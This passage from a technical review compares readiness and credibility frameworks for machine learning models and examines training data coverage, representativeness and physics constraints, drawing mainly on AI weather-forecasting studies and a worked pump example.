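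Teams also earn the points for running a test whether or not the system passes, although Breck and colleagues tell them to fix any system that fails.

The rubric did help as a checklist. When its developers interviewed 36 Google teams, one team discovered a thousand-line file of untested code that created its model's inputs. Another realised that it could not tell if its worldwide service was predicting poorly in a single country. No test on the list was used by more than 80 percent of the teams. The developers set the score bands by comparing scores with people's general impressions of some internal systems, which is weak support for a label like "mission-critical".

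### Levels for data and for trust

*Data Readiness Levels* (Lawrence, 2017) grades datasets, which MLTRL and Google's rubric treat only in part. Lawrence wanted to give project managers a way to discuss the state of a dataset, because projects overran when nobody had budgeted for preparing the data. The scheme has three bands. Band C covers access, from C4, "hearsay data" that someone believes exists, to C1, data that an analyst can legally and practically load. Band B covers whether the records are what people claim they are, including missing values, units and bias in collection. Band A covers whether the data suit a particular task.

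Because Band A depends on the task, the same dataset may be A1 for predicting which customers will leave and only B1 for predicting who will respond to a special offer. The grade therefore applies to a particular context of use, as in PCMM. Lawrence offers only anecdotes as evidence. In one, loading the details of 3,198 conference papers from a website took about six working days, although Lawrence had planned to do it in idle hours over a weekend. In language processing, *We Need to Talk About Data* (2021) later recommended that projects aim for A1.

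*Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) grades spacecraft that make their own decisions on two scales from 1 to 9. It came from a working group of NASA, the US Space Force and the National Reconnaissance Office. The readiness scale covers how well the team has shown that the system works, how realistic its setting is, how finished the software is, and how well the system works with its operators. The trust scale depends on who finds the system's performance acceptable and understandable. At the bottom it is only the designer, then a tester, then an operator, and at level 9 the whole community of operators, including in conditions known to cause errors.

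A hypothetical neural network that steers one satellite to dock with another illustrates the use of separate readiness and trust scales. At readiness level 2, it docks a satellite simplified to a single point. By level 7, it flies on a real satellite but practises against a simulated target, so that a mistake cannot cause a collision. Operators are overconfident if they trust the controller more than its readiness justifies, and a single scale would hide this. However, the trust scale measures acceptance, and operators can accept a system that is wrong in untested conditions. The readiness definitions are also inconsistent. At level 6 the software must meet all flight-code standards, but the entry for level 7 mentions only "early prototypes", in the same words as level 3.

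### What companies use now

The older schemes have not disappeared. Lavin and colleagues recommend Google's rubric for MLTRL's Level 7 review, and an undated teaching case from Mayo Clinic Labs has readers rate a medical system on the MLTRL scale (the right answer is Level 4). But there is little public evidence that anyone uses MLTRL outside its developers' own projects, and the results published in recent years come from schemes that companies built for themselves.

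Booking.com's is the most fully described. Castelli and colleagues assess each system on 25 items, such as accuracy, test coverage, fairness and ownership, and record no gap (0), a small gap (1) or a large gap (2) for each. The quality score is, before rounding:

Q = 100 × (1 − sum of gaps / (2 × number of items))

A system also has a maturity level from 1 to 5. Each level has its own list of requirements, and strengths can't make up for an unmet requirement as they can in the score. For example, a system that is perfect except that no team owns it has one large gap, so it scores 100 × (1 − 2/50) = 96. But it doesn't qualify for any level, because even Level 1 requires an owner.

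The company requires Level 1 for a proof of concept, Level 3 for an ordinary production system and Level 5 for a critical one. A system is critical if, for example, more than four teams or products depend on it or it brings in more than 1 percent of yearly revenue. As in PCMM, the required grades rise with the stakes, but the stakes here are commercial. Castelli and colleagues recommend using the levels unchanged only in organisations without safety-critical applications. They based some thresholds on the spread of the company's own systems, which makes the thresholds achievable but gives little evidence that they are strict enough.

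Every month, software uses a central registry to find most of the gaps, and people judge only the code's readability and modularity. During the two-year rollout, the typical score rose and the tail of low-scoring systems shrank. In experiments, engineers also compared production systems that had no scheduled retraining with simple baselines. In most cases the baseline did no worse, although the systems had beaten baselines when they were new. The company retired dozens of old systems after similar experiments.

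Uber has two scores. *Model Excellence Scores* describes the first, in which engineers set a target range for each of several measurements, such as the freshness of the training data or the accuracy on live traffic, and each use of a model passes or fails overall. *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety*, published in October 2025, describes the second, which combines four kinds of coverage: how many models the team has evaluated in the last 30 days, how many deployments ran first in shadow mode (on live inputs, without affecting users), how much of the code has tests, and how many models have active performance monitoring. By mid-2025, more than 75 percent of critical models had reached at least the "Intermediate" level. Uber says the second score shows whether the safeguards are in place, while the first tracks accuracy and drift.

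Other schemes grade organisations. *AI Application Operations* (2026) uses Microsoft's scale, which runs from 0, where people train and release models by hand, to 4, where retraining and release are fully automatic. The Institute for Ethical AI & Machine Learning's *Machine Learning Maturity Model* is for buyers, who question a supplier under eight headings and look for red flags. Most of the questions are about whether the supplier has particular processes, such as one for checking that its data are representative. A good supplier can still deliver a bad model, so a high score on either scheme is only indirect evidence about any particular prediction.

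### Do higher scores go with fewer failures?

No published study appears to have tested this. The nearest evidence comes from surveys and from companies' reports on their own programmes.

Serban, van der Blom and colleagues (2020), in *Adoption and Effects of Software Engineering Best Practices in Machine Learning*, surveyed 313 practitioners about 29 practices, some of which came from Google's rubric. Teams that had adopted certain sets of practices reported better software quality, agility and traceability, and statistical models could accurately predict these reported effects from the practices. But the study did not count failures. The same people reported both the practices and the effects in one sitting, so teams pleased with their work may have given generous answers to both.

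At Booking.com, Castelli and colleagues found that the business impact of old systems with low scores declined steadily, while high-scoring systems kept theirs. This link is partly built into the score, which includes items for beating a simple baseline and for an effect proven in a live experiment, so a system can lose points just because it stops being useful. In the airport case, too, the reviewers found the gaps after the failure, when they knew what to look for.

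Uber reports a 60 percent improvement in the overall prediction performance of its models after introducing its first score. It doesn't explain how it measured the improvement, and there was no comparison group. The company also introduced automatic retuning of its models, which could account for some of the gain. For the later safety score, Uber says that faults that once went undetected for days are now found within hours, but it gives no incident rates from before or after the change.

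Companies probably have the data to test whether readiness scores predict failures. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorted 156 serious incidents in cloud services that run language models into four types of failure, and the raters agreed closely. If the services had also had readiness scores from before the incidents, the researchers could have checked whether the lower-scoring ones failed more.

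Comparing readiness scores with failure counts would take some care. At Booking.com, teams with several machine learning specialists got higher scores, and such teams might have fewer failures with or without a rubric. Better monitoring also helps people notice more failures, so a system could appear to get worse as its score improves. Critical systems, which face the strictest requirements, often handle the most traffic and so have more chances to fail. A useful study would score systems first, count failures afterwards, and compare systems with similar traffic and staffing. It would also need a score that does not depend on the team's own account. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) graded six organisations partly on such accounts.

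### Which PCMM elements they cover

An assessor who wanted to fill in a PCMM table from these schemes would find plenty for some rows and almost nothing for others.

| PCMM element | MLTRL | ML Test Score | Space autonomy levels | Booking.com |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation (for learned models, data) | Data rules at every level | Checks on inputs and on subgroups | Realism of test conditions | Input validation |
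| Physics fidelity | Some checks against domain assumptions | None | Realism of simulators | None |
| Code verification | Tests and code reviews from Level 3 | Unit and integration tests | Flight-code standards from level 6 | Tests covering at least 80% of code |
| Solution verification | None | Reproducible training and numerical stability, but no error estimate | None | None |
| Validation | Real data from Level 4, live trials at Level 8 | Small live trials; test scores compared with live results | Tests up to real missions | Live experiment, repeated after six months |
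| Uncertainty quantification | Recommended, not required | None | Risks quantified at level 7 | None |

Data Readiness Levels belong almost entirely in the first row. The schemes also cover questions that PCMM leaves out, including who owns a system, whether a team can restore an earlier version, and whether a simpler model would do as well. These questions are very important to a company that runs hundreds of models.

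The rubrics usually call for validation on live traffic, which an online shop has plenty of and the designers of a reactor or a docking satellite do not. For a web service, a failed trial on a small share of users does little harm, so engineers can observe the error directly. When such a trial isn't feasible, the decision depends on an estimate of the error made in advance, which solution verification and uncertainty quantification should provide. Google's reproducibility test doesn't provide that estimate, because runs that agree can all share the same error.

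## Training data as evidence

In the version of PCMM that Oldfield presents, data take the place of geometry, but a reviewer cannot check them in the same way. An engineer who simulates a pump enters its wall thickness and the conductivity of its steel as separate numbers. A reviewer can compare these with the drawing and a materials handbook, change one and rerun the simulation. In a network trained on temperature records, wall thickness affects the predictions only through its effect on those records, and perhaps nobody wrote down how thick the walls were. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) describes the data as an encoding of the requirements for the model.

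Faulty data can also be harder to notice than faulty geometry. If an analyst enters the wrong wall thickness, the simulation will probably disagree with measurements on the real pump. If the thermometer behind the records reads 3 degrees low, the network will learn that error, and testing it on data from the same thermometer will not reveal the problem. Sandia News therefore calls for first proving that the data for training, testing and validation are credible.

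Judging training data as evidence involves three separate properties. Provenance is where the data came from and what people did to them. Coverage is whether the data include the conditions of use. Representativeness is whether conditions occur about as often in the data as in use. A carefully documented log from a pump in a cool basement has good provenance but poor coverage for a pump in a desert. Adding one week of desert records improves the coverage, but the log still doesn't represent a pump that will always run in the desert.

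### Provenance

Developers document provenance with datasheets, data cards and lineage records. A datasheet answers a standard list of questions about a dataset, such as who collected it, why, and what they left out. A data card is a shorter summary for people choosing a dataset. A lineage record is a log, usually kept by software, of every step from the raw source to the final file. It lets people repeat the steps or find out which models used a bad file.

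Documentation of training data helps a reviewer find faults that test scores hide. Ashmore and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic model whose training data include patient identifiers. If patients already diagnosed have distinctive identifiers, the model can score well by relying on the identifiers, but it will fail on new patients. A reviewer who knows how the hospital issued the identifiers can see the problem without running the model.

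The record of a model's training data has to go back to the earliest dataset, because a datasheet for only the latest one can omit the likely cause of an error. Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model and underestimates the strongest winds in tropical cyclones. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) examined two models trained first on ERA5 and then on a different set of weather analyses. The models still predicted peak winds that were too weak, and their wind intensities stayed close to ERA5's. The researchers suggest that ERA5 still influences the models, though they did not isolate the effect of the extra training.

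Test data need the same documentation as training data. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) found that, for 2020 forecasts, changing only the dataset used as the truth can reverse the ranking of weather models.

### Coverage

To measure coverage, a developer first declares the model's operating domain, meaning the conditions in which people may use it. Aviation and automotive safety rules also expect this. Ashmore and colleagues separate ordinary conditions from those that arise when another part of the system fails. For a camera, a fly on the lens is an ordinary condition and a cracked lens is a failure. They also include inputs that an attacker has designed. People rarely collect data with broken cameras, so a dataset may cover ordinary conditions well but contain no examples of failures or attacks.

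The simplest way to measure coverage is to divide the operating domain into cells and count the records in each. Suppose a company has 10,000 hourly records from its pumps. It divides the domain into five bands of water flow and five of air temperature, which makes 25 cells, and considers a cell covered if it holds at least 30 records.

| Region | Cells | Records | Typical error of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
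| Pump nearly dry in the hottest weather | 1 | 4 | 30 degrees |
| All other conditions | 24 | 9,996 | 1 degree |

Coverage is 24 out of 25 cells, or 96 percent, and 99.96 percent of the records lie in covered cells. If the test data have the same mix, the root mean square error is also reassuring:

√((9,996 × 1² + 4 × 30²) / 10,000) ≈ 1.17 degrees

But a nearly dry pump in hot weather is the one most likely to overheat, and there the model is off by 30 degrees.

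Even a perfect result on the four records would prove little. A model that failed 52 percent of the time in that cell would still get all four right about one time in twenty. To rule out a failure rate of 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, the company would need 299 independent successes without a failure. Hours from a single hot afternoon are not independent. An assessor should therefore ask for the number of records in each critical cell, and experts should name those cells before anyone sees the counts.

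Counting cells becomes impractical as the number of conditions grows. Ten conditions with five bands each produce almost 10 million cells. FourCastNet, an AI weather model, takes in 20 variables on a global grid of about a million points.

Checking the range of each variable separately is easy but can miss an unusual combination. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) studied the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. The wind and humidity were each within the range of the training data, but together they carried more moisture north than in any training example for that region. The storm dropped 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, while the local maximum in the training data was 33 mm.

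Distance in feature space is a way to check many variables together. A network converts each input into a list of numbers, called features, and similar inputs tend to get similar lists. If φ(x) is the list for input x, the distance from a new input to the training data is

d(x) = minᵢ ‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖

where xᵢ runs over the training examples. If most training examples lie within 0.8 of their nearest neighbour and a new input lies 3 away, the model is probably working outside its data. Density estimates are similar but count how many examples lie nearby, which prevents one stray record from making a region look covered. Both depend on the features. A network that has never had to distinguish dry running may give a dry pump almost the same features as an idle one, and the distance will be small.

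Ashmore and colleagues also recommend searching for large empty regions in the training data, and say that a system should detect when an input falls in the middle of one. How well a network's own uncertainty estimate can do this is a separate question.

### Representativeness

A developer who knows how often each condition will occur in use can correct the frequencies with importance weights. Each record gets a weight equal to its probability in use divided by its probability in the training data:

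w(x) = p_use(x) / p_train(x)

A record of a condition that will be twice as common in use counts twice. Uneven weights make an estimate less reliable because it then depends on fewer records, and the effective sample size shows roughly how many equally weighted records would be as informative:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

Suppose the company now wants to sell its pumps to farms where hot, dry running makes up 2 percent of operating hours, compared with 0.04 percent in its records. Each of the four critical records gets a weight of 0.02 / 0.0004 = 50, and each of the others gets about 0.98. The weighted root mean square error is √(0.98 × 1² + 0.02 × 30²), or about 4.4 degrees, nearly four times the original error. The effective sample size is about 5,100.

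Although the effective sample size is 5,100, four records contribute 95 percent of the weighted squared error, so the 4.4-degree figure could be badly wrong if those four were unusual. If hot, dry running took up 20 percent of the hours, the effective sample size would fall to about 99. The assessor needs the effective sample size for the critical cell as well as for the whole dataset.

Weights can correct for conditions that are too rare or too common in the training data, but not for conditions that are missing. If the training data contain no dry running, p_train is zero there and the weight is undefined. The company also needs a good estimate of p_use, which may be hard to get before it has any customers. Weighting examples during training is less dependable than weighting a test score. Ashmore and colleagues cite evidence that it can be ineffective for deep networks trained for many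 passes through the data. A likely reason is that a large network ends up fitting every example, and an error near zero stays near zero when multiplied by 50.

Data can be good evidence even if conditions occur in it at different frequencies than in use. A company could run pumps dry on a test stand for 500 hours, which would make dry running far more common in its data than in use. Giving those records weights below 1 would correct the overall error estimate, and the company would have enough records of the condition in which a wrong prediction does the most damage.

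### Removing the strongest cyclones

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, deliberately created a gap in real training data. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but too rare to appear in the record. They trained FourCastNet, which predicts the weather in repeated six-hour steps, on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. They identified strong cyclones by sea-level air pressure, which is lower at the center of a stronger cyclone. They prepared five training sets.

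| Training set | What the researchers removed |
|---|---|
| Full | Nothing |
| noTC | Every sample with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, roughly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5 |
| Rand | As many samples as in noTC, at random, but no strong cyclones |
| noWP | Samples with such a pressure in the tropical Western Pacific |
| noNA | Samples with such a pressure in the tropical North Atlantic |

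The noTC set left out 25 percent of the samples. The researchers trained five models on each set from random starting points, 25 in all, and tested them on the 20 cyclones of 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 fell below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. They call these Category 5. ERA5 makes strong storms look weaker, so only 20 met this threshold, though more real cyclones reached Category 5 in those years. Each model ran from 51 slightly different starting conditions per storm, so the five models from one training set produced 5,100 forecasts.

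Hurricane Lee in 2023 was typical of the 20 storms tested. Almost all of the Full and Rand models' forecasts fell below 970 hPa, though about a day late. Every noTC forecast showed the storm weakening at first and stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. When the researchers started the noTC models from storms that were already stronger than any in their training data, the models forecast that the storms would weaken. No noTC forecast reached the lowest observed pressure for any storm. A few reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable. The Rand models were trained with just as many samples removed and did about as well as the Full models, so the noTC models failed because of the missing cyclones, not the smaller dataset.

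Ordinary scores did not reveal the failure. The Full, Rand and noTC models had similar accuracy on global weather, tropical weather and weaker cyclones, and the noTC models predicted the paths of the strongest storms about as well as the Full models did. As with the pump, the overall error was low because the critical region was small.

The models learned from strong cyclones in other oceans. Those trained without strong Western Pacific cyclones predicted that every Category 5 storm there would intensify, and for 3 of the 13 they did about as well as the Full models. The North Atlantic models also did much better than noTC. Similarly, *Tianmu-TC* (2026) describes a cyclone model that was trained only on the Western North Pacific but also made useful forecasts in five other ocean basins.

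The noTC data still contained plenty of storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, but these did not help. They get their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones get it from the heat that condensing moisture releases. An assessor who checked only the global range of pressure would have judged the dataset complete. Assessors therefore have to check whether the data contain strong examples of the same physical process, which takes expert knowledge as well as statistics.

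The Dubai storm fits this explanation. GraphCast and AIFS, two newer AI weather models, forecast more than 50 mm of rain five days ahead, far above the local maximum in their training data. The 2026 study found many storms of the same type elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere with as much rain or more. It calls learning from such events translocation, and it found no evidence of extrapolation, or learning from weaker events. A third model, FuXi, forecast less than 33 mm, so having similar storms in the training data does not guarantee a good forecast. The evidence for translocation is also weaker here because the researchers adjusted existing models on altered data instead of training new ones from scratch. Training the 25 FourCastNet models took about 700 GPU-days, and GraphCast and AIFS would have taken much longer.

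Researchers disagree about how far the cyclone result applies to newer models. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested three leading AI models on heat, cold and wind that broke local records in 2020 (*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*). The physics-based model was more accurate at almost all lead times, and the AI models made larger errors when records were broken by wider margins.

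Van Velthoven and colleagues reply that those AI models forecast an average of the possible outcomes. If a day is equally likely to reach 38 or 42 degrees, the best average forecast is 40, which will look 2 degrees too low if it is checked only on days that reached 42. Zhang and colleagues had also compared the models on events chosen by the forecast, which avoids this problem, and the physics-based model was still more accurate. But Van Velthoven and colleagues also tested four AI systems that forecast a range of outcomes, and these did better than the leading physics-based system on heat and cold records in 2022 at almost every lead time and margin. Their advantage on wind shrank for the more extreme records. Chalumeau and colleagues found that one such system gave better probabilistic forecasts of cyclone location than the physics-based system for about 90 percent of 41 storms in 2025,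 although its peak winds were too weak.

These results undercut the claim that AI models generally fail beyond local records. They are consistent with the cyclone experiment, because a record for one place can be ordinary weather in another, and the newer models' training data still included strong cyclones. Only the cyclone experiment tested conditions with no training examples from any location, and it tested a single, older model.

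### Splitting the uncertainty that data cause

More data will reduce some of a model's uncertainty but not all of it. *Credibility in Scientific Machine Learning* (Sandia National Laboratories, 2021) describes a project to separate the reducible uncertainty from the rest in models trained on scarce, expensive test results. The team planned to examine the statistical properties of the inputs and sources of noise such as measurement error, then focus its computing and sampling on the uncertainty it could reduce. The data were waveforms from non-destructive tests that help Sandia monitor the nuclear stockpile.

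A common way to do the split uses the law of total variance, where y is the output for input x and θ stands for the model's parameters:

Var(y | x) = E_θ[Var(y | x, θ)] + Var_θ(E[y | x, θ])

The first term is the aleatory part, the average noise that would remain even if the parameters were known. The second is the epistemic part, the disagreement between models that fit the data about equally well.

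Suppose the pump company trains three networks and its thermometer has a noise variance of 4. For a normal hour, the networks predict 59, 60 and 61 degrees, a variance of about 0.7, so noise accounts for 86 percent of the total variance. A better thermometer would reduce this uncertainty far more than additional records, which would hardly help. For a hot, dry hour, the networks predict 80, 95 and 110 degrees, a variance of 150. Disagreement among the networks then accounts for 97 percent of the total, so the company should collect more records from hot, dry hours. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) shows the same split across a range of inputs for a model built from 50 noisy samples.

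Comparing models can fail to reveal that data are missing altogether, because models with the same gap can agree on a wrong answer. All the noTC forecasts of Hurricane Lee were wrong in the same direction, with no sign that they were unreliable. An assessor who finds little disagreement between models should check the coverage of the training data before concluding that the data are sufficient.

Little is public about what Sandia's project achieved. Its website lists two related talks without abstracts, Neal, Bays and colleagues' *Data Credibility in Scientific Machine Learning* and Neal, Acquesta and Rushdi's *Quantifying Data Uncertainty in Scientific Machine Learning*.

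### Web-scale and synthetic data

The developer of a model trained on billions of web pages may know only each page's address and the date when software copied it, whereas the pump company could find out who installed each thermometer. A web page may be a copy of another or the output of an AI system, and its author may be impossible to identify. If the test questions were also on the web, the model may have trained on them, in which case its test score partly measures memory. Web video used to train world models also seldom includes the actions behind what it shows, such as the steering command when a car turns.

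An assessor can still audit a sample. If a developer draws 1,000 records at random from 10 million and fails to trace 37 of them, then about 3.7 percent of the whole dataset is untraceable, give or take 1.2 points. But if an attacker has planted 100 records, the sample has only about a 1 percent chance of including any of them. Planted records can create a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave on inputs the attacker chooses. Ashmore and colleagues list detecting backdoors as an unsolved problem, and they advise getting existing datasets from trustworthy sources and protecting them in transit.

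Synthetic data have a known origin, since the developer made them, but it may be unclear how well they match the real world. Developers use them to cover rare cases for which real records are scarce. *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) starts from Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. Hakim and Agrawal used a weather model that can calculate how each change to the starting conditions alters the forecast. They found small changes that sent the simulated storm west, like Hurricane Sandy in 2012, and gave it a minimum pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. They suggest using such storms as training data, among other uses.

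A storm made this way is only as credible as the weather model that produced it, just as a surrogate inherits the errors of its parent simulation. Ashmore and colleagues want evidence that the simulation behind synthetic data is sound, and note that simulation bugs have affected learned models before. They consider it another open problem to show that synthetic data reflect the real domain and not a quirk of the simulator. In their 2025 paper, Sun and colleagues prefer physics-based storms to storms from generative AI, which nobody had yet shown to produce realistic extremes beyond its training data. They also warn that repeatedly training a generative model on its own output can make it collapse.

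*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) presents StormGen, which generates possible continuations from six hours of observed rainfall. Its developers withheld extreme storms and generated 32 versions of each from its first hours. They also measured how far each generated storm was from its nearest training storm and how closely it resembled independent observations. They needed both measures because a copy of a training storm looks realistic but adds nothing, while a very unusual storm may be impossible.

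Adding real records, where they exist, avoids the problem. WeatherNext Cyclones, the model in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, was trained on a database of historical cyclones as well as global weather analyses. For cyclones from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of track, intensity and size were as accurate as forecasts that leading operational models made a day or more later.

### What levels 0 to 3 could require

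The levels below are the author's own illustration for a data element. They follow PCMM's move from individual judgement to independent review.

| Level | Provenance | Coverage | Representativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody has documented the sources | The developer relies on the size of the dataset | The developer assumes that the data resemble the conditions of use |
| 1 | A datasheet describes the main sources and known gaps | The developer declares an operating domain and compares the range of each variable with it | The developer compares frequencies for a few main conditions |
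| 2 | Lineage records include pretraining and synthetic data, and the developer audits a sample | Experts name the critical regions, and the developer reports the records in each and checks combinations of variables | The developer reports weighted errors and effective sample sizes, overall and for each critical region |
| 3 | Independent reviewers repeat the audit and trace the data behind critical regions | Independent reviewers test the model on regions withheld from training, and the system restricts use where data are missing | Reviewers compare the data with frequencies measured in use |

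An assessor should report all three grades without combining them, as with PCMM's elements. A web-scale model would probably stay at level 1 for provenance, however much text it learned from. Level 3 for coverage would take a lot of computation, judging by the 700 GPU-days for FourCastNet, and developers of larger models might have to accept weaker tests on models they have only adjusted. The assessor would also need to review the grades after each retraining on new data.

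As in PCMM, a high grade would not mean that the data are good enough. The pump company could reach level 2 for coverage by reporting that its critical cell holds four records, so a decision maker needs that number along with the grade. *A Data Quality Scorecard for Assessing the Suitability of Asset*, which scores data for models that predict equipment failures, likewise advises readers not to treat a poor result in one or more areas as a go/no-go threshold.

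## What can stand in for physics fidelity

The pump company's data show how its pumps behaved under recorded conditions. Physics gives engineers reason to expect certain behaviour in conditions nobody has measured. For example, they know from many tests unrelated to pumps that water obeys conservation of mass in a desert as it does in a basement. A simulation gets credit for such knowledge under PCMM's physics element, which Sandia's adapted version replaces with domain awareness. The developer of a learned model could try to earn similar credit by building known laws into the network, by keeping known equations and learning only what they leave out, or by showing that the network has found the right relationships by itself.

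### Which inputs matter

A learned model without such laws lacks causal claims that have survived repeated attempts to disprove them, according to *Consensus statement on the credibility assessment of ML predictors* (Aldieri, Babarenda Gamage and colleagues, 2025). The statement distinguishes biophysical predictors, which are built on such claims, from machine learning predictors, which depend on whatever causal relationships lie behind the correlations in their training data. It was written for the In Silico World Community of Practice, a network of experts on computer models in medicine, and 35 members supported it.

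They conclude that the two kinds of predictor have similar sources of error but differ in how far anyone can trust their lists of inputs. The laws behind a biophysical predictor should indicate which inputs are necessary and sufficient, so an assessor mainly has to check that a new case falls within the laws' limits of validity. A learned predictor's inputs may be sufficient for the data at hand, but some may be superfluous, and an important one may be missing because it was "silent", meaning it hardly varied in the training data.

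Suppose the pump company trains a network to predict motor temperature from load and air temperature. All its pumps stand near sea level, so air pressure hardly varies in the records and the developer leaves it out. The company then sells a pump to a mountain farm at 3,000 metres, where the air is about a quarter less dense and carries away less heat. The motor runs hotter than the network predicts, but a check on the distance to the training data doesn't flag the problem, because the load and air temperature are both similar to those in the training data. An engineer writing a cooling equation would have needed a value for air density and would have noticed that it depends on altitude.

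Aldieri and colleagues suggest a safety layer, software that compares each new case with the training and test data on as many quantities as possible, including those the model does not use. If the case looks unfamiliar, the software refuses to predict or warns the user. This means more work for developers. If twenty quantities can be measured and the model needs only five, they still have to record all twenty for every case. The software also cannot check a quantity that nobody recorded.

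Models built on explicit laws can also leave out relevant inputs. The standard epidemic equations omit quarantine, and the formula for the foam strike on Columbia omitted the tile's denser lower layer. But a reviewer can read an equation and ask why a term is missing, whereas inspecting a network's parameters won't reveal a missing input.

### Building a law into the network

Developers can make a network respect a known law with a soft constraint, which penalises violations during training, or a hard constraint, which makes violations impossible by design.

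Suppose a network predicts how 10 kilograms of water per second divides between two pipes. It predicts 6.3 and 3.9, which add up to 10.2, so it has created 0.2 kilograms of water per second from nothing. With a soft constraint, the developer adds the squared violation to the loss:

Loss = α × penalty + (1 − α) × mean squared error

Here the penalty is (6.3 + 3.9 − 10)² = 0.04, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. *Towards Physically-consistent, Data-driven Models of Convection* (2020) applies this loss to a network that imitates convection, the vertical movement of warm and cool air. Raising α reduced the network's violations of conservation laws but made its predictions less accurate. *Achieving Conservation of Energy in Neural Network Emulators for Climate Modeling* (2019) reports that weighting accuracy and conservation equally gave mediocre results on both. A penalty also doesn't guarantee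 that the network will obey the law on new inputs, because training only makes violations small on average where the developer measured them.

There are two common ways to impose a hard constraint. The network can predict only the first flow, 6.3, and the program then calculates the second as 10 − 6.3 = 3.7. Alternatively, the program can adjust the network's two predictions to the nearest pair that satisfies the law, 6.2 and 3.8. Either way, the flows add up to 10 for every input, including inputs unlike the training data. *Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems* (2019) puts the calculation in fixed layers inside the network, so that training also takes account of errors in the calculated outputs. In the 2020 convection study, the outputs of a network of this kind satisfied the laws to within rounding error and were about as accurate as those of an unconstrained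 network.

However, the law fixes only the total. If the true flows are 5 and 5, the corrected prediction of 6.2 and 3.8 conserves mass but is wrong by 1.2 in each pipe. A hard constraint can also impose a law that does not hold. If the junction leaks, the true outflows add up to less than 10, and the network cannot predict that. *Hard-Constrained Neural Networks with Physics-Embedded Architecture for Residual Dynamics Learning* (2025) describes the same problem in networks whose structure conserves energy. These networks stay stable for a long time but cannot by themselves represent friction, so a pendulum in such a model would never stop swinging.

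Constraints can help with extrapolation. The 2019 energy study tested its networks in a climate 4 degrees warmer than the training climate. The hard-constrained network and one with a very small penalty weight (0.01) both did better there than the unconstrained network.

ACE2, a learned model of the whole atmosphere, uses hard constraints to conserve air and water. After each six-hour step, the program corrects the surface pressure p:

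p′(t) = p(t) − ⟨p_dry(t) − p_dry(t−1)⟩

Here p_dry is the part of the pressure due to dry air, and the angle brackets mean the global average. If the network's step adds 0.3 pascals of dry air on average, the program subtracts 0.3 pascals everywhere. *ACE2* (2024) reports that without this correction the global average drifted by up to 20 pascals, equivalent to about 2 kilograms of air over every square metre. The correction keeps the total right but does not check whether the air is in the right place.

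These constraints also do not ensure that the model responds correctly to a change. *Examining Fast Radiatively Driven Responses Using Machine-Learning Weather Emulators* (2026) describes adding air and moisture constraints to an earlier version of ACE and then quadrupling the carbon dioxide. The constraints did not produce the correct rapid response, and one way of conserving moisture produced a response with the wrong sign.

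*Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (2026) reports that ACE2-SOM, a version of ACE2 coupled to a simple ocean, clearly failed to conserve energy when carbon dioxide was suddenly quadrupled. The model had no energy constraint. Its training data probably contributed, since they came from simulated climates that had already settled at present-day, doubled or quadrupled carbon dioxide. There, high carbon dioxide always comes with a warm ocean, but after a sudden increase the ocean is still cool. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) therefore requires training data to span the combinations of conditions in which the model will operate. *Disentangling* also tested a further constraint, which adjusts the temperature by the same amount everywhere after each step.

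### Keeping the equations and learning the rest

A hybrid model retains the known equations and uses a network only for what they leave out. In a universal differential equation, the rate of change of the system's state x is

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x; θ)

where f contains the known equations and g is a network with parameters θ. The epidemic model in which Acquesta used a network for quarantine is an example. If g is small, the equations do most of the work and an assessor can give them the usual credit. If g is large, the network may be covering for equations that are wrong.

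Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2023), in *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate*, built NeuralGCM on this principle. One part of the model solves the established equations for the movement of air and heat around the globe. A neural network then predicts, for one vertical column of air at a time, the effects of processes too small for the global grid, such as clouds and rainfall. The model adds the two contributions to advance the forecast by one time step. During training, the researchers ran the whole model over several days of weather and adjusted the network to reduce the forecast error, so the network learned to predict effects that improve the forecast when combined with the equations.

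NeuralGCM was about as accurate as the best physics-based and learned models for forecasts up to at least 10 days ahead. In a simulation of one year, it produced 83 tropical cyclones, against 86 in the ERA5 weather record. A much more detailed physics-based model produced 40 when measured at NeuralGCM's coarser resolution. NeuralGCM and GraphCast, a purely learned model, were also trained on weather up to 2017 and tested on the next five years. GraphCast's errors grew as the test weather got further from the training period, while NeuralGCM's showed no clear trend.

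NeuralGCM's equations did not always keep it stable. Of 37 simulations meant to last 40 years, 22 reached the end. With the ocean 1 or 2 degrees warmer, the model reproduced some of the changes that climate scientists expect. At 4 degrees warmer, its response diverged from their expectations.

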